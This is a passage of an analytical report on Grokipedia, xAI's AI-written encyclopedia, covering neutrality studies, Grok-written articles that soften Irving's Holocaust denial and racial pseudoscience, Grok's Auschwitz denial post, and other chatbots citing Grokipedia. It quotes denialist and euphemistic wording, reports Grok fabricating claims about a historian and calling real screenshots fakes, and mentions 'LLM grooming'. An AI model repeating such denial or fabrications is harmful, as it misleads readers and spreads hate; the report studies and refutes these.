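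The Ghent researchers gave their AI judges a definition of neutrality taken from Wikipedia's neutral point of view rule. They chose it because it is widely understood and Grokipedia offers no alternative, but they knew it might favour Wikipedia. To test this, they removed the definition and repeated the ratings for 100 pairs of articles. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* reports that 86 per cent of the ratings did not change, and fewer than 5 per cent switched between favourable and unfavourable. However, a language model trained on Wikipedia many times may judge neutrality by Wikipedia's standards even without the definition, and this test can't rule that out.

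A better standard would be the judgment of readers who disagree with each other. Researchers could show matched passages to panels of conservatives and liberals, without naming the encyclopedias, and ask whether each was fair, but none of the five studies did this. An article that both groups accepted would have a stronger claim to neutrality than one that scored well against any single definition.

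### Musk's candidates and other possible causes

If the slant came from Musk's personal interests, the politicians he supports should benefit most. His political committee, America PAC, reported more than $270 million in independent spending in the 2024 and 2026 elections. Koch and Posztos compared 27 Republicans in races where the committee had spent at least $100,000 with 31 Republicans in similarly contested races where it had not. The first group's biographies had shifted to the right by 0.172 and the second group's by 0.156, a difference of 0.016 that was not statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval −0.039 to 0.072).

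The result is evidence against strong favouritism. The interval excludes an extra shift of more than 0.072, half of what other Republicans in the sample received. With groups of this size, the test could have missed a smaller shift. It compares Republicans only with other Republicans, so it can't detect a general advantage for the party, which would suit Musk just as well.

The researchers also checked whether Grokipedia had edited articles on Musk-backed candidates more often during the campaign. They found that it had edited 22 per cent of these articles, compared with 26 per cent of those on other candidates. This is weaker evidence, because Grok stopped reviewing users' suggestions in April 2026 and would have had little opportunity to favour anyone that way for much of the campaign.

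Another possible cause is xAI's instructions to Grok. In the early version of their preprint, Yasseri and Mohammadi suggested that the rightward shift in sources might reflect "a systematic decision by the creators", but conceded that nobody could examine this without the prompts. The published article does not include the suggestion. An instruction to distrust the mainstream press could plausibly cause such a shift, since the remaining outlets would be further to the right on average. It is less obvious why that instruction would make biographies of liberal Democrats sound more liberal.

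The stretched spectrum may also have nothing to do with xAI's views. Any language model that writes a politician's biography might draw heavily on the politician's own website and speeches, and adopt their language. Koch and Posztos say they can't tell whether other models would write the biographies the same way. Someone could test this fairly easily by asking Grok and several other models to write about the same politicians from the same sources, with and without an instruction to treat the press as biased. If every model stretched the spectrum, the cause would be AI authorship in general. If only Grok did, and only with the instruction, the cause would be the decision to distrust the press.

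## Holocaust denial and racial pseudoscience in Grokipedia and in later Grok answers

The comparisons of political slant mostly involve subjects on which informed people disagree, such as gun control or the merits of a senator. An encyclopedia also has to recognise when a question is settled. It can reasonably treat a question as settled when several independent kinds of evidence lead to the same answer and those who reject it have had a chance to argue their case and failed. Dissent alone doesn't keep a question open, because nearly every established fact has dissenters.

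The Holocaust passes this test, but in November 2025 reporters found that Grok had treated the established accounts of it, and of several claims about race, as suspect.

### David Irving in Grokipedia and in court

David Irving, a self-taught British writer on Nazi Germany, has publicly denied the Holocaust since 1988. On 17 November 2025, The Guardian's *White nationalist talking points and racial pseudoscience* quoted Grokipedia's article about him. Grok, which wrote the article, said that in "wider dissident communities" he stood for resistance to the "institutional suppression of unorthodox historical inquiry". It said his opponents had made "coordinated efforts to silence dissent" and had not refuted him as scholars. Grok attributed "mainstream dismissals" of Irving to "sources with evident anti-revisionist biases, such as advocacy groups", and added that his "archival rigor continues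 to be praised within these circles".

Irving had in fact received a scholarly refutation, in a libel trial he started. He sued the American historian Deborah Lipstadt and her publisher, Penguin, because she had called him a Holocaust denier in a book. *Irving V. Lipstadt*, an article on Encyclopedia.com, explains that in the United States he would have had to prove she had recklessly disregarded the truth. He chose England, where Lipstadt and Penguin had to prove her claims were true.

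The trial began in January 2000 and lasted 32 days, according to the Irving Trial Archive's *Irving v Penguin Books & Lipstadt*. The defence called no Holocaust survivors because it did not want to put the Holocaust itself on trial. It relied instead on six expert reports. Irving represented himself, according to the heading of the High Court of Justice's *Irving v. Penguin Books Limited, Deborah E. Lipstat* (2000), so he could challenge the experts in person. One of them, the historian Richard J. Evans, had compared Irving's books with the documents they cited. Evans has since reported several false statements in the Grokipedia article about him.

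On 11 April 2000 Mr Justice Gray, sitting without a jury, ruled for Lipstadt and Penguin. He found that Irving had "persistently and deliberately misrepresented and manipulated historical evidence" and was "an active Holocaust denier". McFee's *Where did David Irving go Wrong?* also quotes his finding that Irving had "a political agenda". After considering Irving's arguments about Auschwitz, Gray concluded that no fair-minded historian would seriously doubt that hundreds of thousands of Jews had been killed in the gas chambers there. Lord Justice Pill summarised the case in *Appeal* for the Court of Appeal, which in July 2001 refused Irving permission to challenge the ruling.

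The Guardian doesn't report whether Grokipedia's article described the trial elsewhere. If it did, the article contradicted itself.

The charge of suppression has some truth. Several countries barred Irving in the 1990s, and Austria imprisoned him in 2006 for denying the gas chambers at Auschwitz. One can reasonably object to such laws. But scholars also refuted his claims, and in London Irving himself sued over someone else's book.

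Some of the entry's wording only reports what Irving's admirers believe, since it attributes the praise to "dissident communities". But the phrase "evident anti-revisionist biases" is Grok's own description of his critics. Writing that people praise Irving's "archival rigor" also assumes that he has it, although the court had found that he manipulated what he took from the archives.

### How a charge of bias replaces an answer

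"Revisionist" is the name Holocaust deniers prefer for themselves, so an "anti-revisionist" bias amounts to a tendency to reject Holocaust denial. Suppose a historian with no opinion of Irving checks his footnotes and finds that he misquoted a document. Once she publishes this, she too is a critic of revisionism, and Grokipedia's sentence gives readers a reason to discount her. By that reasoning, no finding against Irving could count, however careful the research. The February 2025 instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk of spreading misinformation likewise dismissed critics because of what they concluded.

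Bias is a good reason to check a claim. Lipstadt and Penguin had an obvious interest in the outcome, and the experts testified for their side. Gray dealt with this by examining the evidence and hearing Irving's replies. Grokipedia accuses critics of bias without naming any document they misread. Its only example of a critic is "advocacy groups", which are much easier to dismiss as biased than a High Court judge.

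Irving's admirers made this argument long before Grokipedia existed. Conspiracy Watch, a French organisation that monitors conspiracy theories, quotes writers who called him the "best historian of our time" and blamed "court historians and Zionists" for slandering him. Grok could have learned the argument from such texts, but nobody outside xAI can trace the wording to a source.

The same argument appears in other Grokipedia articles that The Guardian examined. They attribute "ideological commitments to human genetic uniformity" to critics of racial nationalism, and "systemic ideological biases" to academics and journalists who link white nationalism with white supremacy. They attribute "institutional biases favoring rapid decolonization narratives" to critics of Rhodesia, the state that became Zimbabwe after white minority rule ended. In the quoted passages, Grok gives reasons these people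 might object but doesn't show what they got wrong.

Grokipedia's low priority for sources that use labels such as "pseudoscience" may encourage this. Under such a rule, Grok might rank a source lower for calling Irving a Holocaust denier, even though a court established that he is one. Grokipedia's preference for self-published material may also contribute, and Prospect adds that its articles can interpret primary sources in a contrarian way. If Grok gives weight to what a denier publishes about himself and discounts what others write about him, the article will tend to resemble his own account. Both explanations are plausible, but no one can test them properly unless xAI publishes its instructions.

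### Euphemism and order

Grok also made extreme views sound milder by describing them in vague or scholarly terms. The phrases below come from The Guardian's report of 17 November 2025.

| Subject | Grokipedia's wording | Plainer description |
|---|---|---|
| The National Alliance | An organisation for "the preservation and advancement of the European racial heritage" | A group whose ultimate aim was a white nationalist overthrow of the US government |
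| *The Turner Diaries*, in the entry on its author, William Pierce | "Individual resistance against perceived societal decay" | A novel of race war that inspired the Oklahoma City bombing |
| The government of Rhodesia | "Constrained minority governance" | Rule by the white minority |
| Jared Taylor's politics | "Intellectualizing white preservation" | White supremacism |

Landymore, writing for Futurism, gives another example, "advancement of peoples of European descent", which Grokipedia used in place of "white nationalist".

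Encyclopedias try to avoid insults, and "white supremacist" is a judgement as well as a description, so a milder phrase isn't always a distortion. But a euphemism fails when it removes the fact that makes the subject worth an article. Readers can't tell from "individual resistance" that Pierce's novel is about exterminating people. Grokipedia's separate entry on the book did mention its "advocacy for total racial war" and its portrayal of mass extermination as a moral duty, but then attributed criticism of the book to institutions "prone to framing such texts through lenses of hate".

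Sometimes Grok went beyond softening a claim and endorsed it. Revilo Oliver, an American professor who died in 1994, wrote that Jews had invented a "hoax" about gas chambers. Grokipedia presented his opinion about race as proven, stating that he had "demonstrated that civilizational competence requires racial homogeneity".

The order of facts can mislead even when each one is accurate. On 28 October 2025, the day after Grokipedia launched, The Atlantic's Matteo Wong observed that its article on Adolf Hitler put his "rapid economic achievements" ahead of events such as the Holocaust. NBC News reported on 20 November that the article first mentioned the Holocaust after about 13,000 words. Wikipedia's article mentions it in the first paragraph. Since most people read only a small part of a web page, many of Grokipedia's readers would never have reached the first mention.

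The Intercept's *Elon Musk’s Anti-Woke Wikipedia Is Calling Hitler “The Führer”* (2025) also objects that the article used Hitler's title. This is weaker evidence, since "Führer und Reichskanzler" was the office he held from 1934 and a historian can use the term without admiring him. The delay in mentioning the Holocaust is much harder to defend, because the murder of six million people is central to why Hitler matters.

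### From accepted facts to rejected conclusions

The articles on race are more technical, moving from a finding that scientists accept to a conclusion that they don't. The entry on eugenics follows the 1904 definition by Francis Galton, who coined the word, and presents the subject as a science of the influences that "improve the inborn qualities of a race". It correctly states that many human traits have substantial genetic components, then accuses opponents of downplaying the evidence for egalitarian reasons.

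The evidence on heredity doesn't support the claims about race that these arguments rely on. Differences between individuals in a group can be largely genetic even when the difference between two groups is not genetic at all. If a farmer sows two fields from the same bag of mixed seed and fertilises only one, the plants within each field will differ partly because of their genes, but the difference between the fields will come from the fertiliser. Whether a state should decide who has children is a moral and political question that no measurement of heredity could settle.

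Grokipedia's entry on the Caucasian race cited a 2002 study by the geneticist Noah Rosenberg and his colleagues, who used software to group people by their DNA. The entry said the study had inferred six major clusters, one of them "aligning with the Caucasian category". But such software sorts people into as many clusters as the researcher requests, so getting six clusters does not show that there are six races. Rosenberg told The Guardian that such analyses "should not be taken as support for a racial understanding of human population genetics". He added that his study agreed with more than fifty years of research that does not support biological concepts of race.

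Grokipedia is right that human populations differ genetically in patterned ways, but its claim that these patterns bolster "race realism" has a much weaker basis than the entry suggested. Other entries relied on pre-war racial types and skull measurements. Kevin Bird, an evolutionary biologist who often criticises such writing, told The Guardian that he had never seen a document this extreme in its selective citation.

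The entry on Rhodesia made a similarly unsupported argument about economics. It credited the white minority government with higher incomes, literacy and life expectancy "for the broader population", and drew a lesson about "skills-prioritizing systems over purely demographic mandates", which means limiting who may vote. Average income doesn't show how much of the money reached the black majority. Even if everyone's living standards had improved, that would not establish that denying people political power caused the improvement.

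The same reasoning appears in Grokipedia's coverage of current politics. The Journal, an Irish news site, found a Grokipedia article arguing that immigrants in Ireland are more likely to commit crimes. Because the Irish police do not break down crime by nationality or ethnicity, the article relied on the make-up of the prison population. Those figures also depend on who gets caught, who gets bail and how long sentences last, so they are a poor substitute for a crime rate.

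### Whether the articles have changed

Some wording changed within weeks. The Intercept reports that the Hitler article originally began by calling him "the Austrian-born Führer of Germany", and that Grok replaced this in November 2025 with "an Austrian-born German politician and dictator". A caption in the same report implies that the earlier version mentioned the Holocaust sooner, so the revision may have improved the first sentence but made the rest of the article worse.

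Wong found on 28 October that Grokipedia presented "white genocide" as something now happening. The @grok account had kept raising this conspiracy theory in May 2025. *Elon Musk’s latest move*, an undated EDMO post by Dezső apparently written after December 2025, reports that the site still highlighted the theory's "empirical basis". The Journal, also in an undated report, says that a false claim linking the spread of HIV to pornography seemed to have disappeared. Grok, or somebody at xAI, was evidently correcting some, but not all, of the errors that reporters had publicised.

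The Guardian quoted the Irving article four days before version 0.2 appeared and about four months before Grok apparently rewrote the whole encyclopedia in March 2026. It is unclear whether any of the quoted wording survived. If the March rewrite kept it, readers could not get it removed between late April and September because Grok was not reviewing suggestions.

### What selected articles can establish

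The Guardian named nearly twenty entries when the site had more than 800,000. Its reporter looked for far-right subjects and published the most striking passages, which is a sensible way to expose a problem but can't show what share of Grokipedia's articles on history or race contain similar material. The examples do prove that Grok's fact-checking let these passages through and that Musk had not kept his promise to "purge out the propaganda".

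The same argument against critics appears in Grokipedia's articles on a British Holocaust denier, an African state and eugenics, so the passages are probably not isolated slips. To find out how common the argument is, researchers could take the articles on every person whom Wikipedia classes as a Holocaust denier, add those on a random sample of other historians, and ask readers who don't know the source to mark each unsupported charge of bias.

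The Intercept misreads a sentence it quotes from Grokipedia as an attack on Germany's domestic intelligence service. The sentence criticises media coverage of the Alternative for Germany, a far-right party, for highlighting the service's scrutiny of the party while "downplaying policy achievements". The article may still favour the party, since it devotes a whole section to alleged media bias.

When The Guardian asked xAI for comment, it received an apparently automated reply within seconds, "Legacy Media Lies". Like the Irving article, the reply accused the critic without answering the criticism. Agence France-Presse reported in October 2025 that several right-wing figures had welcomed Grokipedia, including the Russian philosopher Aleksandr Dugin, who preferred its article about him to Wikipedia's. A stronger defence of these articles would be that Wikipedia often labels people in its opening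 sentence, before describing what they did. That is a reasonable complaint about style, but an encyclopedia could address it by describing Irving's conduct and the court's findings first, without casting doubt on either.

### The answer about Auschwitz

Days after The Guardian's report, Grok's public account also faced criticism over Holocaust denial. A user had asked in French for its view under a post by a French neo-Nazi convicted of Holocaust denial. According to NDTV's *French Prosecutors Seek Charges Against Elon Musk's X Over Child Abuse Content*, Grok answered that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were designed for "disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus". The Jewish Chronicle (2025) adds that Grok cited the plans of the crematoria and their ventilation systems as evidence, and compares its claims with Irving's.

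The camp's staff did use Zyklon B against lice, and deniers' arguments often include such facts. Grok's answer is denial because it presents this use in place of the murders. Survivors' testimony, Nazi documents and post-war court records all show that the SS also used the gas to kill people.

According to the Greek magazine LiFO, which summarises reporting by The Guardian, Grok also claimed that the accepted account persisted because of laws that suppress re-examination and a "taboo" on discussing it. In later posts it alleged that a "lobby" had disproportionate influence over the media and political funding. In May Grok had questioned the death toll, suggesting that someone might have manipulated the numbers. This answer went much further by denying how the victims died, but both answers treated the acceptance of a fact as a sign of pressure.

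heise online's *Next Holocaust denial by Grok* reports that the Auschwitz memorial museum made the answer public. The Times of Israel's *French authorities probing Grok AI over ‘Holocaust-denying comments’* reports that the answer was still on X at 18:00 GMT on Wednesday 19 November, with a million views. It disappeared that evening after about three days. Grok then acknowledged that it had been wrong and cited the evidence for the murder of more than a million people at the camp, but it also claimed that some screenshots of its posts were fakes. On Friday 21 November, Grok accurately answered the Associated Press's questions about Auschwitz, according to a report carried by the Bangladeshi news agency UNB.

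X gave no explanation alongside the corrections. The neo-Nazi's post may have influenced the answer, much as hostile threads did in July, or Grok may have found denialist pages while searching. An instruction to distrust established accounts could have contributed too. The Associated Press's test can't show which of these causes was responsible, because the AP ran it after the scandal and probably without the original thread. A better test would be to ask the same version of Grok the same question in French and English, with and without the neo-Nazi's post above it.

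### The case in Paris

Denying the Holocaust is a crime in France. Three ministers reported the posts to prosecutors, and the Ligue des droits de l'homme and SOS Racisme also filed complaints. The Paris prosecutor's office had been investigating X since 12 January 2025, originally over allegedly biased algorithms. In November it added the posts to that inquiry and said it would analyse how the AI worked.

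The case has since grown beyond this one answer. Reuters' *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk's X* (2026) lists suspected offences that include denial of crimes against humanity, complicity in distributing sexual images of minors, and Grok-generated sexual deepfakes. Prosecutors said experts they consulted believed safeguards could have prevented Grok from producing such material. DW reports that investigators searched X's Paris offices in February 2026 and summoned employees as witnesses for late April. Musk did not appear for a voluntary interview on 20 April. In July 2025, before the Auschwitz answer, he had denied the initial accusations and called the inquiry "politically motivated".

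Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reported on 7 May that investigating judges had taken charge of the case. The prosecutor asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino, xAI and two related companies under formal investigation, which in French procedure can lead to a trial but is not a finding of guilt. The request was apparently still open in late August. Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026) says that Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutor's cybercrime section, again called for Musk to be placed under formal investigation in a book due out on 2 September.

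A conviction would establish legal responsibility, which is separate from the technical cause. But the analysis of how Grok works could be valuable if the court publishes it, because investigators can demand the instructions and search results behind the answer, which journalists have never been able to do.

### The Anti-Defamation League's comparison

The most systematic test of Grok on this subject comes from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. Its *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), published on 28 January, compared Grok with ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama. Between August and October 2025, ADL researchers held more than 25,000 conversations with the models on 37 topics. The tests included survey questions, open-ended questions, longer conversations, and requests to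 summarise documents and interpret images. People and AI systems graded how well each model recognised and countered antisemitic material.

In the ADL's test of six models, Claude came first with 80 points out of 100, and Tom's Guide reports that Grok came last. All six had weaknesses, especially in summarising documents, where models sometimes supplied arguments for a hateful theory with no warning or counterargument. The ADL tried to imitate ordinary users, not people trying to break the systems, so the test does not reproduce the threads that led to Grok's worst posts. It also ended before the Auschwitz answer, and the ADL warns that the same models might perform differently later.

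The ADL is an advocacy group, the kind of source that Grokipedia's article on Irving dismissed. Its 25,000 conversations are still worth considering, but its purpose matters when judging what it chose to count as antisemitism. The score combines classic claims about Jews, including Holocaust denial, with anti-Zionist claims and extremism in general. Informed people disagree about when opposition to Zionism is antisemitic, so a model might lose points for presenting both sides of a real dispute, as well as for presenting two sides on the gas chambers, where it deserves to lose them. The ADL found that the models generally rebutted Holocaust denial better than anti-Zionist or extremist material, so Grok's last place overall does not show how often it failed on denial.

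## Other AI systems and search engines that cite Grokipedia

Chatbots made by xAI's competitors, including ChatGPT, now cite Grokipedia. Their users can come across its claims and mistakes without visiting the site or having heard of it.

### How an article gets into another chatbot's answer

To list a page, a search engine first downloads it with a program called a crawler and adds it to an index. It then ranks the page against others on the same subject, partly by how many sites link to it. *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026) uses data from Ahrefs, a company that sells software for tracking search results and employs Law. It reports that about 8,000 sites link to Grokipedia and two million link to Wikipedia. When Grokipedia appeared in Google's results, its average position was about 41st, compared with 12th for Wikipedia.

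A chatbot that searches the web while answering uses only a few of the pages it finds. A long encyclopedia article has a good chance of being among them if its subject is a minor company or a little-known historian, because there may be only a handful of pages on that subject, compared with thousands on a famous one. Grok can write such an article without waiting for a volunteer to take an interest. In Law's sample of 100,000 matched pairs, Grokipedia's articles were about 13 per cent longer than Wikipedia's and had an average of 68 external links in their references, compared with 40, though neither length nor the number of links is a measure of accuracy.

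The chatbot then paraphrases part of the page and usually adds a link, which shows where a claim came from but not whether anyone checked it.

A Grokipedia article, or a page that repeats one, may also end up in the training text of a new model, which could then repeat the article's claims without a link. Journalists have documented the earlier steps, but it is unclear whether any developer has trained a model on Grokipedia.

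### The Guardian's test of GPT-5.2

On 24 January 2026 The Guardian reported on a test of GPT-5.2, then the latest model behind ChatGPT. According to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT cites Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source multiple times*, the reporters asked more than a dozen questions, and the answers cited Grokipedia nine times, on subjects including Iran's political structures and Holocaust deniers. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* adds that one question concerned alleged ties between the Iranian government and the telecommunications company MTN-Irancell. ChatGPT's answers on that subject were more assertive, according to The Indian Express.

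ChatGPT did not cite Grokipedia when the reporters asked about the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, media bias against Donald Trump or the HIV/AIDS epidemic. The Free Press Journal's *Is Wikipedia's End Near?* suggests that the model uses Grokipedia mainly when it has few alternatives. This fits how retrieval works, though OpenAI could also have filtered results on sensitive subjects. In either case, errors about obscure subjects are the most likely to reach readers, who are least able to recognise them.

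The test proves that ChatGPT used Grokipedia, but it can't show how often, because the reporters chose the questions and one answer can contain several citations. The evidence about Anthropic's chatbot Claude is even weaker. The Indian Express mentions answers about petroleum production and Scottish ales, while Gizmodo attributes the reports about Claude to social media users.

### How often chatbots cite it

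The Verge published larger numbers a week after The Guardian's report. According to the extract in beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*, Ahrefs tested ChatGPT with 13.6 million prompts. More than 263,000 responses, or 1.9 per cent, cited Grokipedia, covering about 95,000 of its pages between them. The English Wikipedia appeared in 2.9 million responses, or 21 per cent.

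Ahrefs also found citations of Grokipedia in other companies' products. Storyboard18, an Indian site that covers marketing, reports The Verge's figures as about 8,600 answers from Google's Gemini, 7,700 from Microsoft's Copilot, 567 from AI Overviews (the summaries at the top of Google's search results) and two from Perplexity. These totals can't be compared as rates without the number of prompts for each product.

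Grokipedia's prominence also varied between products. Jim Yu, who runs the analytics firm BrightEdge, told The Verge that AI Overviews typically listed it as a supplement alongside several other sources. ChatGPT often put it among the first sources it cited. Yu said both used it largely for "non-sensitive queries", such as definitions.

By early March, Ahrefs had counted 356,200 citations of Grokipedia across AI products, most of them from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, a conversational version of its search. DiResta and Robertson use this figure, rounded to 356,000, and Koch and Posztos take it from them, so all three publications depend on one company's count. Law doesn't say how many AI answers Ahrefs examined, so readers can't convert the total into a percentage. The 13.6 million prompts apply only to the ChatGPT figure from January.

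| Measure | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 13.6 million ChatGPT responses, reported January 2026 (Ahrefs) | 1.9% | 21% |
| Citations across several AI products, reported March 2026 (Ahrefs) | 356,200 | 24,914,778 |
| Share of all ChatGPT citations, early 2026 | 0.01–0.02% (Profound) | 13.15% (Similarweb, US only) |

The figures in the last row come from two other companies. The News International's *ChatGPT and Google Gemini increasingly cite Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* reports the estimate by Profound, a marketing platform, which found that the share had been growing since mid-November. The Wikipedia figure is from Similarweb's *The Most Cited Domains by LLMs*.

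Profound's estimate is about a hundredth of Ahrefs' 1.9 per cent, partly because Ahrefs counted responses and Profound counted citations, and one response can have many citations. That could explain the whole gap only if the average response had about a hundred citations, which is implausible. The companies must also have used quite different prompts, and a set with more encyclopedic questions would produce more citations of encyclopedias. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of what ordinary users see, but in both companies' data Grokipedia was a minor source, far behind Wikipedia.

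Law estimates that Wikipedia received 1,615 times as much traffic from search engines as Grokipedia, but only 70 times as many AI citations. He attributes the difference between AI products to AI Overviews relying heavily on Google's ordinary results, where Grokipedia ranked poorly. ChatGPT seemed less likely than Google's products to cite Wikipedia, but not less likely to cite Grokipedia.

### One claim about Richard Evans

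The clearest documented case concerns Richard J. Evans, the historian from the Irving trial. In November 2025, he publicly pointed out false statements in the Grokipedia article about him. When The Guardian tested GPT-5.2 the following January, ChatGPT cited Grokipedia and repeated a false claim about his work as an expert witness. The Indian Express notes that the claim had already been debunked, so the correction was available on the web when ChatGPT repeated it.

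So far the claim has gone from one company's model to another's. Suppose a student then copies ChatGPT's answer into a web page about the Irving trial and leaves out the link. A crawler indexes the page. The next time Grok revises its article on Evans, it searches for confirmation, finds the student's page and cites it. The claim now seems to have independent support, although its only basis is still the sentence that Grok made up. If a developer then trains a model on the article, the student's page and a few copies of ChatGPT's answer, the claim appears several times in the training data, which makes the model more likely to repeat it.

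This is circular sourcing, in which a claim ends up as evidence for itself. Parts of the circle already exist, since Grokipedia has cited Grok's conversations with users, for example in its article on Guy Verhofstadt. But nobody seems to have documented a single claim completing the whole circle.

Because Grok copied so much of Wikipedia, a chatbot that cites both encyclopedias for a statement may be giving the reader the same source twice. In Law's comparison of 10,000 pairs of articles, the average similarity of meaning was 0.79 out of 1, while other pages that ranked for the same searches averaged about 0.61.

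Wikipedia's errors spread in the same way, and probably further, because chatbots cite it much more often. But readers can usually correct Wikipedia themselves, whereas Grok approved no corrections to Grokipedia for about five months in 2026. DiResta and Robertson point out that an encyclopedia frozen this way could keep supplying outdated or false statements to other systems. Correcting an article also doesn't remove existing copies or anything a model has learned from them.

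Koch and Posztos suggest that AI systems citing Grokipedia also adopt its more polarised picture of American politicians. Whether they do would depend on what they take from a page. If ChatGPT uses only the date when a senator took office, the slant of the biography does not affect the answer. Nobody has yet measured how much of the polarisation reaches the answers. A fairly simple test would be to ask a chatbot about the same politicians with and without Grokipedia among its search results.

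Citations by other AI systems also give people a reason to manipulate Grokipedia. Gizmodo describes "LLM grooming", in which malicious actors flood the internet with AI-generated text to influence language models. On Grokipedia, someone who gets a false detail past Grok needs only one page that looks like an encyclopedia article. The Tow Center had already found attempts at political manipulation among users' suggestions, though there is no documented case of one reaching ChatGPT.

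### What the developers said

OpenAI told The Guardian that ChatGPT's web search "aims to draw from a broad range of publicly available sources and viewpoints". The company said it filtered links associated with severe harms and that citations let users see which sources informed an answer. A spokesperson gave The Verge a similar reply, adding that users could judge the sources' reliability. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI was also working on ways to filter out low-credibility information and influence campaigns. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic immediately answered Gizmodo's questions.

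OpenAI's defence has some merit, because ChatGPT's citation let the Guardian trace the claim about Evans to Grokipedia. @grok's replies on X often don't cite their sources. But a user who asks about an obscure subject usually can't judge the source, and many won't know that a language model wrote it. In comments reported by Trinity College Dublin, Yasseri warned that "fluency is easily mistaken for reliability" and that citing Grokipedia could reinforce existing biases and errors.

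The phrase "sources and viewpoints" has the same weakness as xAI's instruction to consult "all parties", since the false claim about Evans was not a viewpoint. A filter for severe harms would probably miss the claim, because an error in a historian's biography isn't dangerous in that sense. OpenAI's search feature could give Grokipedia a prominent place among the established authorities, even though OpenAI had apparently not set out to replace them.

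### Google rankings and traffic

Grokipedia's audience has risen and fallen several times. According to Similarweb, visits from the United States peaked at more than 460,000 on 28 October 2025, the day after the launch, and fell to about 35,000 a day in the second week of November. Google then began sending it many more readers. In early February 2026, search analysts including Glenn Gabe and Malte Landwehr reported a sharp drop in its rankings in Google's ordinary results and AI products. By the middle of the month, Wikipedia ranked above Grokipedia in searches for "Grokipedia".

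Law wrote on 3 March that Grokipedia's traffic from search engines had fallen to an estimated 1.3 million page views a month, half its peak. Stan Ventures, a search-marketing company, later reported that the number of searches for which Grokipedia ranked in Google's top three had fallen from a peak of 25,172 to 7,103 in April. It also found that citations in AI Overviews had declined along with the rankings, which supports Law's view that the two are linked.

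It is unclear why Google's rankings changed. Google may have judged the articles to be poor, changed how it treats all mass-produced text, or responded to user behavior. Rankings fell again between August and September, around the time of a Google anti-spam update, but the timing doesn't prove that the update targeted Grokipedia or caused the fall.

Grokipedia still had readers after the drop in February. In June Similarweb ranked it the 11,022nd website in the world, according to DiResta and Robertson. Similarweb's estimate of visits that month includes people who arrived by any route, so it doesn't contradict Law's much lower figure for search alone. Stan Ventures claims that ChatGPT had stopped citing Grokipedia before the site's Google rankings finished falling, but in Law's March count ChatGPT was still one of the two largest sources of citations. Both could be right if Law's total included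 older answers.

### Why Wikipedia won't cite it

Wikipedia's editors deprecated Grokipedia as a source before The Guardian's test. The Chenab Times' *Wikipedia Declares ‘Grokipedia’ an Unreliable Source* reports that they did so in late 2025, giving it the second most severe rating on the perennial sources list. They said that its content failed Wikipedia's verifiability standards, that language models are generally unreliable, and that citing it risked circular sourcing and copyright problems.

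Citing Grokipedia on Wikipedia would risk circular sourcing. Suppose Grok copies an unsourced error from a Wikipedia article. If an editor could then cite Grokipedia for the same sentence, the error would gain a reference without anyone having checked it. It would also spread further, because chatbots often cite Wikipedia and developers train models on it. Wikipedia keeps Grokipedia out of its references, which blocks one of the more damaging ways for a false claim to return to AI systems looking better sourced.

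The objection to circular sourcing doesn't depend on politics. Wikipedia excludes its own articles as sources for the same reason, and an encyclopedia with the opposite slant would create the same problem if it had copied as much of Wikipedia's text. Musk's supporters might still see the decision as retaliation by the editors he had attacked, and the *Daily Mail* and other outlets on the right have had the same rating.

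The rating applies only to Wikipedia's own articles. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft can ignore it, and their products were citing Grokipedia after the editors made their decision. Gildersleve (2025), in *Grokipedia falls flat, but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia's future*, sees a larger problem for Wikipedia in AI tools taking over both its content and its audience. Readers who get the answer from a chatbot have less reason to open the article, so they are less likely to notice a mistake and correct it.

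## The argument for distrusting established sources, and the replies

xAI could be right about the press and Wikipedia and still have written bad instructions for Grok, so Grok's failures don't prove the company wrong. Musk's complaint that Wikipedia passes on the slant of "legacy media" should be judged separately.

The best argument for xAI's policy is that many established sources get their claims from the same places. Newspapers reprint stories from the same news agencies, reporters quote the same officials, and Wikipedia's editors cite the newspapers. A language model trained on these sources may repeat a claim because it appears in five hundred places, even if all five hundred took it from one person. If that person was wrong, or if reporters with similar politics chose which claims to repeat, the model will be wrong and sound certain. On this view, a developer should tell the model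 to give established sources less weight than their number suggests.

### Two errors in the press

On 8 September 2002, *The New York Times* reported, relying heavily on unnamed officials in the Bush administration, that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. That same morning, Vice President Dick Cheney cited the newspaper on television to support the administration's case. Viewers might have thought that two independent sources agreed, though both claims came from the same government. Investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found no active nuclear weapons programme and concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. In May 2004 the newspaper's editors admitted to readers that some of its coverage of Iraq "was not as rigorous as it should have been".

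*The Washington Post* made a different kind of mistake in February 2020, when it treated an open question as settled. One of its headlines accused Senator Tom Cotton of repeating a "conspiracy theory" about the coronavirus that was "already debunked", after he suggested that the virus might have come from a laboratory in Wuhan. About fifteen months later, the newspaper removed both phrases and explained that nobody had determined where the virus came from. A model trained on such articles could easily have made the same mistake.

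Famous errors can't show how often newspapers are wrong, or whether the posts on X that Grok might use instead are wrong less often. An instruction to prefer official sources to the press wouldn't have stopped the Iraq story, because it came from officials. Established institutions, including the newspapers' own editors and government investigators, corrected the errors. That doesn't excuse the delay, which for the Iraq story lasted until after the war had begun.

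### Evidence of slant in Wikipedia

Bias is hard to measure when people disagree about what an unbiased article would look like. Greenstein and Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, avoided this problem by comparing Wikipedia with *Encyclopædia Britannica*, whose articles are by experts. They matched 3,918 pairs of articles on American politics, all from 8 June 2012, and looked for 1,000 phrases typical of one party or the other. Republicans, for example, tend to say "death tax" where Democrats say "estate tax". An article's slant depends on which party's phrases it uses more, and its bias is the size of that slant, whichever party it favors.

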